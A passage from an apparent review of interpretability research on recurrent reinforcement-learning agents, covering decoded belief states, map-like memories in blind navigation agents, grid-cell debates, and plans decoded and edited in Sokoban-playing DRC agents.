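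Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same kind of geometry in recurrent networks, including LSTMs. Randomly initialised networks fitted it poorly. Some of the processes they studied need infinitely many hidden states in an ordinary model but have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum states. The networks' activations matched the compact description. So the belief to look for is not always a list of probabilities over the states in the experimenter's model.

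A network's activations can match the geometry of correct beliefs even if the network never updates a belief step by step. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier positions, adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. These corrections produce a different fractal from the one the correct beliefs form, and later computation turns it into the correct one.

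An intervention can test whether a network uses the decoded belief. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (*Beliefs in Feedback*, 2026) trained transformers to predict the behaviour of two interacting machines and found the belief about each machine in a separate part of the activations. Replacing the belief about one machine with the belief from a different sequence moved the prediction about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs, but the method didn't work for every process they tried.

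All four studies used networks trained for prediction, and keeping the whole belief usually improves prediction. The equivalent test for a reward-trained agent in the two-cue maze would be to wait for one "up" cue, edit the hidden state so that the decoded belief falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and then give a second "up" cue. If the network updates a belief, the decoded belief should then be 0.80 rather than 0.94, and the agent's value estimates should change to match.

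### Linear memory and log-beliefs

Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so it might seem that only a nonlinear network could follow it. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a linear one is sometimes enough. They work with the logarithm of the belief, leaving out the normalisation:

$$w_k = \log\left(T \exp(w_{k-1})\right) + \log p(o_k \mid s)$$

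Here $w_k$ has one entry per environment state, $T$ contains the transition probabilities, and the last term is the log-probability of the new observation in each state. Exponentiating the entries of $w_k$ and dividing by their sum recovers the belief.

If every state leads to exactly one next state and no two states merge, $T$ only rearranges the entries. The logarithm and exponential then cancel, leaving the linear update $w_k = P w_{k-1} + \log p(o_k \mid s)$, where $P$ is that rearrangement. In the two-cue maze the treasure doesn't move, so each "up" cue adds $\log 4 = 1.39$ to the difference between the entries for "up" and "down". Zhao and colleagues also proved a version for deterministic transitions in which states can merge. With random movement the cancellation fails, because the probability of being in a cell is a sum over the cells the agent may have come from.

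For environments that are nearly deterministic, they designed an approximation:

$$w_k = (1 - \delta) P w_{k-1} + \delta \log p(o_k \mid s)$$

The constant $\delta$ controls how quickly old evidence fades. If transitions depart from the deterministic pattern with a probability of order $\varepsilon$, then with a suitable $\delta$ the rate of wrong guesses about the current state shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, as it does for the exact Bayesian filter.

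This filter identifies the most likely state well but doesn't preserve the belief. If it starts with equal entries in the noisy-cue maze and receives only "up" cues, the difference between its entries never exceeds $\log 4$, so the implied probability of "up" never exceeds 0.80. The true belief is above 0.999 after five cues.

These proofs show what a linear memory can hold, but they don't show what training for reward produces. Zhao and colleagues also trained agents in a small game played on a ring of 12 positions. A standard linear memory trained from scratch did worse than the hand-built approximation, both with 12 units and with 256. The exact log-beliefs are a sufficient statistic, but they were a poor input at first because their values kept falling further below zero. Once converted to probabilities, they gave the best returns.

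### Is the gradient of the value enough?

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose that a recurrent agent needs less than the belief. They consider continuous control, such as making a robot walk, where the state $x$ changes at a rate $f(x) + g(x)u$ and $u$ is the action. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest future cost achievable from $x$. Its gradient $\lambda = \nabla_x V$, called the co-state, gives the change in future cost for a small change in each state variable. If actions have a quadratic cost with matrix $R$, the best action is

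$$u = -R^{-1} g(x)^\top \lambda$$

The action therefore depends on future costs only through $\lambda$, and Leeftink and colleagues suggest that the hidden state plays the role of $\lambda$. They call the two accounts "nested rather than opposed" because the gradient is computed from the belief.

The difference is clearest when the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian. The best action then depends only on the mean of the belief. If $V(x) = x^2$, a belief centred on 3 metres gives a gradient of 6 whether its standard deviation is 0.1 metres or 1 metre. A network that stored only the gradient could act correctly without recording how uncertain it was.

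But the agent also needs its memory to update its estimate when the next observation arrives. Suppose a sensor with a standard deviation of 1 metre now gives a reading of 4 metres. The agent that was unsure should move its estimate to 3.5 metres, and the one that was nearly certain should move to about 3.01. The gradient was 6 in both cases, so it doesn't determine the update. Leeftink and colleagues avoid this problem in their exact analysis by assuming that the uncertainty has settled to a constant level. When the uncertainty varies with the agent's history, the gradient alone is generally not enough.

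They tested the proposal on a nonlinear system with two variables, only one of which the agent observes. They computed the optimal co-states numerically, then fitted linear probes to predict them from the hidden states of agents trained for reward. As a baseline, they predicted the co-state linearly from the true state, with an $R^2$ of about 0.87. Only one of six kinds of recurrent cell clearly beat its baseline, with an $R^2$ of 0.91, and the LSTM reached 0.73. In all six, the state was easier to decode than the co-state.

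Beating the linear baseline isn't conclusive either, because the gradient in a nonlinear system is a nonlinear function of the state. A hidden state that contained many such functions could beat the baseline without representing the gradient in particular. Adding a training objective that pushed the hidden state towards the estimated gradient raised five of the six cells above the baseline. So networks can learn this representation, but training on reward alone mostly didn't produce it.

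If a network stores log-beliefs in a linear memory, the first and second "up" cues should move its hidden state by the same amount in the same direction. If it stores probabilities, the second cue should move it about half as far as the first, because the belief rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and then only to 0.94.

To test the value-gradient account, a researcher could switch off a robot's sensor for periods of different lengths and compare moments when the belief has the same mean but a different spread. If the hidden state holds the belief, the spread should be decodable from it, and the agent should rely more on the next reading after a longer gap. If it holds only the gradient, neither should happen. The researcher could also train a second agent in the same environment with a different reward function. After the same history, both agents would have the same belief but different gradients,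 so a probe for the belief should work equally well on both only if they store it.

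## Do navigation agents carry maps in their memory?

Finding the way through an unfamiliar house is a much harder version of the T-maze problem. A full belief would assign a probability to every possible floor plan, and nobody can calculate that belief to compare it with the hidden state. Navigation researchers therefore use a looser standard and ask whether the hidden state contains a map. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) define a map as any spatial representation that supports intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They trained agents with almost no senses to see whether such a representation would develop.

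### Blind agents in unseen houses

The agents move through simulated 3D copies of real houses. Each episode sets a goal as coordinates relative to the starting point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. The agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. It has no camera or touch sensor. At each step it receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action, and a signal that changes when the goal is less than half a metre away. The network is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units, so its hidden state, including the cell state, has 3,072 numbers.

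During training, the agent earned a reward for each step that shortened the walkable path to the goal, and a bonus for reaching it. The simulator calculates that path from the floor plan, so the reward carries some information about the layout. But the agent never receives the reward as an input, and the test houses are new to it, so anything its hidden state holds about a test house must come from the current episode.

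In 1,008 test episodes the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Wijmans and colleagues measured the efficiency of their routes with

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i S_i \, \frac{d_i}{\max(d_i, l_i)}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest path and $l_i$ is the distance the agent walked. Walking 16 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.625. The blind agents averaged 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for an agent with a depth camera. A simple rule-based navigator, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits, scored only 46%, even though an oracle told it whether to go left or right at each wall.

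The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls. When Wijmans and colleagues instead trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, the agents took almost perfectly efficient routes and didn't follow walls, but they never succeeded in a new house. They had stored the house in their weights and had little need to build a map during the episode.

### What the agent never observes

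A blind agent receives its exact position at every step, so a decoder could easily recover that position from the agent's hidden state, but this would show only that the LSTM had kept its latest input. The interesting variables are those missing from the current input, such as whether the last move hit something, where the agent was earlier, and where the walls are.

To detect a collision, the agent has to compare its new position with its previous one and notice that a forward step moved it less than usual. A linear probe on the hidden state detected collisions in new houses with 98% accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing. They don't report how common collisions were, so the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome is unknown and could be much higher than 50%.

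They then retrained the probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The ten most heavily weighted of the 3,072 units were enough for 96% accuracy. A t-SNE plot of those ten units showed four clusters: one for collisions, one for successful forward moves and two for turns. This is a compact code for something the agent has to infer, although the inference requires remembering only the previous step. Nobody edited the ten units to see whether the agent would stop reacting to walls.

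To find out how much of its history the agent uses, Wijmans and colleagues recomputed the hidden state at each step from only the last $k$ observations. With $k = 1$ the agent almost never succeeded, and its performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, or about 89 metres of travel. Cutting off memory puts the agent in situations it never met in training, so they also trained agents with limited memory from the start. Even 256 steps, the most they could feasibly train, wasn't enough to match unlimited memory. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on old information, but these tests don't identify what that information is.

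### Transplanting a memory

Wijmans and colleagues next copied an agent's final hidden state into a second agent of the same design, which began at the first agent's starting point with the same goal. They trained the second agent's own weights for reward on many such copied hidden states, while leaving the first agent unchanged. In new houses, the second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

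Only part of this gain comes from the memory. A second agent that started with a hidden state of zeros scored about 72%, 13 points below the one that inherited the trained agent's memory. Some of the remaining gain arises because the second agent attempts only the episodes that the first one completed, and on those the first agent's own efficiency works out at about 66%. In another control, the second agent inherited its memory from an untrained LSTM that had received the inputs along the trained agent's path. It did no better than the agent that started with zeros. The trained memory therefore accounts for the rise from 72% to 85%, which is still large for an agent that can't see.

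The inherited memory was equally useful for walking from the goal back to the start. It also helped the second agent avoid detours. In a sample of 216 hand-labelled episodes, 62% contained at least one loop, and the average loop was 8.2 metres long. The second agent usually skipped these loops and sometimes crossed floor that the first had never visited. When the first agent had taken an inefficient route, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of that route on the way to the goal and 0.55 metres on the way back.

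Unlike a probe, a transplant doesn't require researchers to guess what the map looks like, and information raises the score only if it helps a network of the same design reach the goal. In a further test, Wijmans and colleagues removed the second agent's position and heading sensor and trained it with some extra rewards. It could still often complete journeys of up to 5 metres using the inherited memory and a record of its last action.

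But the second agent is a powerful decoder. It was trained for reward on the first agent's memories and may have learned to extract information that the first agent never used. To test whether the first agent uses the stored layout, a researcher could keep its weights unchanged and start it with its own memory of an earlier visit to the same house or to a different one. If it does use the layout, a memory of the same house should help it and a memory of a different house should mislead it. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the agent always began training episodes with an empty memory.

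A short list of turning points, without a floor plan, could also explain the transplant result. The list would guide the second agent in either direction, and walking straight between the points would take the agent slightly off the original path.

### Decoding the floor plan

To look for the layout itself, Wijmans and colleagues trained a convolutional decoder to draw the house from above, marking each cell of a 96 × 96 grid as walkable or blocked. The drawings covered only places within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent had been. They were scored by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the drawn and true plans divided by the area that either covers. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained networks. If the drawn and true areas are the same size, these scores correspond to overlaps of about 49% and 22% of each area.

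Some of the detail comes from what the decoder learned about houses in general. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder needs this general information to draw places the agent never visited.

The decoder may do better on trained networks than on untrained ones just because training helps the hidden state retain the agent's path. Everywhere the agent has stood is walkable, so a record of its path reveals part of the floor plan, and the decoder can predict much of the rest. An untrained LSTM tends to lose old inputs, including those that record the path. A decoder given only the list of visited positions would be a useful baseline. Without it, the result shows that training makes the hidden state retain more of the journey, but not that the agent has inferred where the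 walls are.

Wijmans and colleagues also decoded the agent's past positions from its current hidden state. Their decoder estimated where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders trained on hidden states from unrelated episodes. That baseline is fairly weak, because the agent's current position alone narrows down where it could have been.

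The errors were larger for positions on detours, and Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours because they don't help it reach the goal. This is plausible and fits the finding by Lambrechts and colleagues that agents gradually lose information about variables that don't affect reward. But detours are irregular, and a decoder trained to minimise its average error will tend to predict a typical path, so it would do worse on detours even if the agent's memory were equally vague about everything. The second agent's avoidance of detours doesn't show that the memory has lost them either, since an agent that clearly remembered a dead end would also avoid it. Stronger evidence would come from decoding the same detour just before and just after the agent leaves it, and checking whether the error rises faster than it does over the same number of steps on an ordinary stretch of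 path.

### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues could not show that an agent with a depth camera had a map in its memory. The overlap between decoded and true floor plans was 40.1% for the trained agent and 42.9% for an untrained network. The trained agent had higher balanced accuracy, at 61.8% against 53.1%. Balanced accuracy is probably more informative here, because a decoder can get a high overlap by marking nearly everything as walkable. The higher balanced accuracy suggests that the trained agent's memory holds a little information about the layout.

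Their explanation is that training finds the easiest solution that works. A sighted agent can walk around obstacles when it sees them, so it has little need to remember them. A blind agent can reach distant goals efficiently only by remembering what it has bumped into. They also suggest that the sighted agent might store a sparser map, such as a network of connected places, and fill in the details from the camera.

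The transplant was not repeated with sighted agents, because they already navigate almost perfectly and a second sighted agent would have little room to improve. A blind second agent could still improve. If it were given a sighted agent's memory and found shorter routes, that memory would have to contain something like a map, even if a decoder can't reconstruct it.

### ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that spend much longer in one environment. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96 × 96 grid with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. The agent sees only a 9 × 11 window around itself. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum, and an episode can last up to 100,000 steps. Every episode has a new layout. The agent is model-free and has a 512-unit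 GRU.

The agent's behaviour looks like that of an animal that remembers places. It first explores in widening loops around its starting point, then returns to known food by fairly direct routes. Across 7,978 analysed choices, five agents preferred places they had visited recently and places where they had seen more cows, and tended to avoid places where they had met predators.

Unlike the blind agents, this agent doesn't receive its position, so it would have to infer it, presumably from how the view shifts as it moves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted ridge regressions on the first 75% of each episode to predict the agent's earlier and later positions from its hidden state, then tested them on the rest. They could decode position relative to the start better than chance for 50 to 100 steps into both the past and the future, but could not decode position relative to the agent's own orientation.

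However, the main agents had an auxiliary loss. Another output layer predicted the agent's current position from the hidden state, and training minimised

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2\right]$$

alongside the reward objective, where $p_t$ is the true position relative to the start. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this loss, decoding fell to chance. The agents also earned less reward in large arenas, though not in small ones.

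The paper nevertheless describes the agents' planning-like behaviour as arising "purely through emergent dynamics" and their decoded representations as evidence of emergent memory and planning. The ablation contradicts this for position. Training supplied the network's true position at every step and rewarded the network for making that position readable by a small output layer, so it is unsurprising that another simple decoder can read it too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute the ablated agent's lower reward to its inability to encode position from the reward objective alone.

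The agent's method of tracking its position and its foraging behaviour can still reasonably count as emergent. No one designed the tracking method, which the agent has to use without help at test time, over thousands of steps in new arenas. The foraging behaviour seems to come from the reward, since removing the auxiliary loss had little effect on how the agents moved. But that result also weakens the link between the representation and the behaviour. If agents without a decodable position move in much the same way, they may find their way back to food by some other means, or they may store position in a form that ridge regression can't decode.

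### How far smooth movement gets a decoder

The auxiliary loss concerned only the current position, but that position may be enough to decode positions 100 steps away, without a memory of the route or a plan. An agent moves at most one cell at a time and spends about a quarter of its steps asleep, so its current position gives a lot of information about where it was and where it will be.

An agent with no memory or plan might wander at random, moving east or west on half its steps and north or south on the others. After 100 steps, its east–west displacement has a standard deviation of about 7 cells. If its positions are spread evenly across the arena's 96-cell width, their standard deviation is about 28 cells. Ignoring the walls, its current east–west position therefore explains $1 - 50/768$, or about 93%, of the variance in its position 100 steps later.

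Simmons-Edler and colleagues used the agent's average displacement as their chance level, and they describe the decoder's target in one place as displacement from the current position. This target is harder to predict, but current position still helps. An agent near the eastern edge has probably come from further west and will probably go back there. If the spread of positions stays constant over time and $\rho$ is the correlation between positions $\Delta$ steps apart, the current position explains

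$$R^2 = \frac{(1-\rho)^2}{2(1-\rho)} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of the variance in displacement. With $\rho = 0.5$ this is 25%. The formula is the same for past and future displacement, so a hidden state that held only the current position could produce decoding in both directions.

To show that the hidden state holds more than the agent's current position and recent moves, a decoder that reads it must predict better than one given the true current position and the last few moves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues don't report this comparison. They find that decoders for the past and the future rely on increasingly different units as the time gap grows. If only the current position mattered, the two sets of weights should be roughly proportional, so the difference hints that the hidden state holds other information too. That information could be just the direction of travel, and some of the difference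 could be noise, because weights become noisier when there is less to predict.

The same decoding worked much less well for the blind agents in houses. The decoder could predict their displacement 10 steps ahead, but at longer ranges its error was no better than chance. Wijmans and colleagues point out that the decoder failed badly when agents later turned back, which an agent trying to reach its goal quickly would not do if it knew in advance that the way was blocked.

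### Grid-like and place-like units

In neuroscience, "cognitive map" often implies a mechanism that combines place cells with grid cells. A grid cell fires at many locations, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Wijmans and colleagues don't claim that their agents have either kind of cell, and they leave the question of grid-like units to future work.

Other recurrent networks do develop such units. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks on navigation tasks that required path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements, here from velocity inputs. Some units developed grid-like patterns, while others responded near borders or in bands. Earlier, *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016) reported units with stable place fields in networks trained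 on harder localisation tasks. Those units had little or no tuning to heading, although they all received it as an input.

These networks were trained on the correct position, so it is unsurprising that they encoded it. Researchers disagree about why the code sometimes looks like a grid. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argue in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that path integration leads to hexagonal grids when the units' activity can't be negative. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to test such claims in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit that scored as grid-like. Networks trained to output coordinates, or simple bumps of activity centred on different places, didn't develop grids. Grids appeared when the target was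 a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition.

The theory itself explains why the target matters. It looks for the spatial code $g$ that best reconstructs the targets $P$:

$$\min_g \lVert P - g g^\top P \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } g^\top g = 1$$

The solution depends on $P$ only through $PP^\top$, the similarity between the targets at different positions. If that similarity depends only on distance, the best codes are waves at the spatial frequency where the targets have the most power. A plain bump has most of its power at the lowest frequencies. Subtracting a wider bump removes these and leaves the most power at one particular wavelength. Three waves of that wavelength at 60 degrees to each other add up to a hexagonal grid. The target's width should therefore set the grid's spacing, as Schaeffer and colleagues found.

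Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that these results fit their theory, because grids appear robustly where it predicts them and not elsewhere. They thereby concede that path integration alone isn't enough to produce grids.

Schaeffer's group also dispute the claim of robustness. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), they varied the shape of the target within the range the theory allows. Only one setting matched the performance of the best known target, and only with one of three random seeds. With another architecture, reducing dropout or changing the learning rate removed the regular patterns without making the network worse at tracking position. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) also found that grid-like units depend on the learning rate,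 and produced them in a memoryless network that estimated its location from images. A grid-like unit therefore does not necessarily show that a network performs path integration, or even that it has memory.

The better evidence for the spatial interpretation comes from animals. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) describe an experiment in which removing a type of receptor disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells, and the animals became worse at path integration. They also explain why grid cells suit path integration. The cells come in groups that share one pattern shifted to different positions. If one cell in a group is active and the animal steps north, the next active cell is always the same one, wherever the animal is, so a single rule for updating works everywhere. They don't consider the models' sensitivity to parameters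 a decisive objection, since the brain could use the right ones. They are more troubled that some of the models require place cells to have a ring of inhibition, which real place cells don't have.

Other training objectives may also be less fragile. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports that grid-like and place-like units coexisted robustly across 1,000 configurations of a network trained to predict its sensory input, although place-like units dominated in some.

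For research on agents, this dispute mainly shows that the presence of grids is a poor test for a map. Thousands of networks tracked position accurately without grids, and most of the choices that produced grids had little to do with how well the network navigated.

### Spatial codes without navigation

Place-like units appear even more easily. *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007) describes a network that extracts slowly changing features from its visual input, then makes the resulting code sparse. Whether the units come to represent the simulated animal's place, its heading or what it is looking at depends only on how the animal moves. *Time Makes Space* (2024) trained networks to encode continuous streams of sensory experience. Typically about a tenth of the hidden units were active, and around 80% of those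 carried far more spatial information than the inputs did. Smooth movement can therefore produce spatial codes during training, as well as help a decoder afterwards.

*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* reports units resembling place, border and head-direction cells in networks built to recognise objects, including untrained networks with random weights. A linear decoder could recover the viewer's position from the networks' activity, even after the researchers removed the most strongly tuned units.

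Reviewers of that work defended the spatial interpretation. They pointed out that the virtual room had distinctive walls, so simple visual features could have identified each location. Rodents' place cells also keep working in the dark, when a purely visual network has no input. Most of the tuned units in the networks depended on viewing direction, and their tuning was weaker than in the brain. One reviewer argued that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is easy and is weak evidence about spatial cognition. A better test would be to make the network navigate, then remove the tuned units and see whether it can still find its way. The researchers replied that they were offering a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain, and that anyone claiming that special spatial cells exist should have to rule it out.

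The study of blind agents includes a test of this kind, using untrained networks. For blind agents, random weights did not help in the transplant and gave much poorer floor plans, so the null hypothesis fails. For sighted agents, the untrained network matched or beat the trained one on overlap and was only moderately worse on balanced accuracy, as would be expected if a camera image already contains much of what the decoder needs. The evidence for a learned map is therefore strongest in the blind agents.

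## Do agents represent future states, and do they act on them?

A decoder could predict the blind navigation agents' movements only about ten steps ahead. Planning ahead matters more in Sokoban, where one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Three studies of Sokoban agents give detailed evidence that an agent trained only for reward can store a plan and act on it.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

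In Sokoban, the agent walks around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. The playable area in these studies is normally 8 × 8 squares. The agent sees the whole board and nothing happens by chance, so it doesn't need memory to know where things are, and the interesting contents of its hidden state concern what will happen next.

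All three studies examine the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Convolutional layers encode the board, and then three convolutional LSTM layers process it. The three layers run three times before each move:

$$s_{t,n} = f(i_t, s_{t,n-1}), \quad n = 1, 2, 3, \qquad s_{t,0} = s_{t-1,3}$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded board and $s$ is the hidden state of all three layers. The input is the same on every pass, so the second and third passes add computation but no new information. The DRC has no built-in world model or search algorithm. It learns from rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level, minus a small penalty per step. The agent that Bush and colleagues trained for 250 million steps solved 97.3% of new levels.

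DRC agents solve more levels if researchers first make them stand still for a few steps. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six such steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. The board doesn't change while the agent waits, so the gain must come from the extra passes through the network.

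Because the memory is convolutional, it keeps the layout of the board, and researchers can decode it one square at a time.

### Decoding a plan square by square

For each square, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it and the side from which the agent will next enter it. Either label can also be "never". Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode had ended.

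The table shows macro F1 scores, averaged from the scores that Bush and colleagues report for each class. The memory scores are for the second layer.

| What the probe receives | Agent's next entry | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Memory, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Observation, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The single-square observation is a weak baseline, since it shows only whether that square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. But such a small linear probe can't search for a route across the board, so the network must already have done most of that search.

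When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The walking routes had more mistakes than the box routes, mostly on stretches where the agent wasn't pushing anything. Nearly all the mistakes disappeared later in the episode.

They also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes with 10,240 weights to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's whole cell state. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the observation, so the plan seems to be organised by place rather than by time. A nonlinear decoder might still recover the list by following the arrows from the agent's position, at least where routes don't cross.

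### How the plan changes before the agent moves

In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes. They decoded the plan after each pass and compared it with what the agent later did. The match improved over the 15 passes in all three layers.

Drawings from hand-built levels show some of these changes. In one level, the decoded route for a box first goes through a short corridor, which would cut the agent off from another box, and then changes to a longer path. In others, two boxes have routes to the same target until one route changes. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during an episode, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels.

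A more systematic test used levels with a dead-end corridor. One box and its target are at the far end, and another target is at the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the entrance box onto its target first blocks the corridor permanently. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps for corridors of 2 squares, one for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. We'd expect this if a route spreads back from the far end by about four squares per step and the agent avoids blocking the corridor only once the route reaches the entrance.

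Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC for two billion steps and found that its plans extend far into the future. A probe on the hidden state correctly predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. The probe's overall F1 score, which unlike that figure also counts predicted pushes that never happened, was 86.4%.

They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. They think the cycles give the network time to complete its plan. The decoded plan did improve faster during cycles, by 0.96 points of F1 per step compared with 0.60 at the same stage of other episodes. But plans were worse when cycles began (51% against 68%), so they had more room to improve.

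Two other experiments are more convincing. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also made the agent wait whenever it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for 30 steps or more. Most cycles therefore have the same effect as waiting. The network doesn't seem to represent that the agent is in a cycle, since a probe for this did little better than always giving the same answer.

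### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues took the probe's weights $w_k$ for class $k$ and added them to the cell state $g$ at chosen squares:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the probe's score for class $k$ by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. Until the agent began to follow the long route, they also added a direction vector at its start. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar length.

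| Route edited | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often succeeded too, and their success rates varied widely between sets. These levels have only two sensible routes, so disturbing the hidden state along one is sometimes enough to send the agent along the other. The gap in success rates between the two kinds of vector is a better measure of the plan's influence. It is 60 percentage points or more for the agent's route, but only 25 for the box's route in the first layer.

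A further experiment improved the agent's play on 200 dead-end corridor levels, none of which it could solve without waiting. The researchers added the vector for "the agent will step here" to the target at the corridor's entrance. When made in the second layer, this edit often led the agent to push the nearby box out of the way and solve the level. The edit concerned only where the agent would walk, but it changed where the agent pushed a box. The network must therefore compare these two parts of the plan, or at least use one to constrain the other.

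In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, on difficult levels from the standard collection. They changed the hidden state $h$ by the smallest amount that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2} \max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

where $p$ is the probe's weight vector for the intended direction. They edited only the square that the box or agent occupied. The agent's action changed as intended in 49.3% of cases for box directions but only 7.1% for agent directions. Some box edits failed because the push would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%.

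The agent's walking route seems much less influential here than in the hand-built levels. One reason is that Bush and colleagues edited a whole route at every step, whereas here a single edited square contradicts the rest of the stored plan. Another is that the agent usually has boxes to push, so its box plan largely determines where it walks.

### Channels that hold the plan

A probe combines all the numbers at a square. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, instead asked what each number represents on its own. They used the DRC from the 2024 study, which has three layers that each store 32 numbers for every square. Each of the 32 numbers, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board called a channel, so the DRC has 96 channels in total.

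They inspected every channel by hand and classified 59 as path channels. Twenty of these mark where the agent will push a box in a particular direction, ten mark where the agent itself will move, and 29 combine several directions. In a "box down" channel, a strong activation at a square means the agent will push a box down from there. Some path channels represent roughly the next ten steps, and others later steps. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened.

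To test whether the agent depends on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased their memory at each step by setting their previous values to zero, then let the network recompute them from the current board and the other channels. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased the memory of a random 37 path channels. This cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop for the 37 non-path channels.

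This shows that the agent needs the information stored in the path channels, but not that the channels' labels are correct. To test the labels, the researchers edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with the best-case probe results from 2024.

| What researchers edited | Box movement | Agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Individual channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
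| The directions found by probes | 82.5% | 20.7% |

They conclude that the earlier probes found a predictive representation but not a causal one, because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. This conclusion is reasonable for the agent's movements but too strong for boxes, where the difference is only 3.8 points and both figures have a margin of error of more than 2 points. The probe figures also come from a separate experiment on hard levels.

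The agent-movement channels still score much lower than the box channels. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and they didn't restrict the test to those moments.

### How convolution kernels extend a route

The path channels also make it possible to see how the network builds its plan. A convolution kernel is a small grid of weights that determines how activity in one channel affects another channel at nearby squares. In a simplified form, for a plan that uses only pushes to the right ($R$) and down ($D$), a pass changes the "right" channel at column $x$ and row $y$ by

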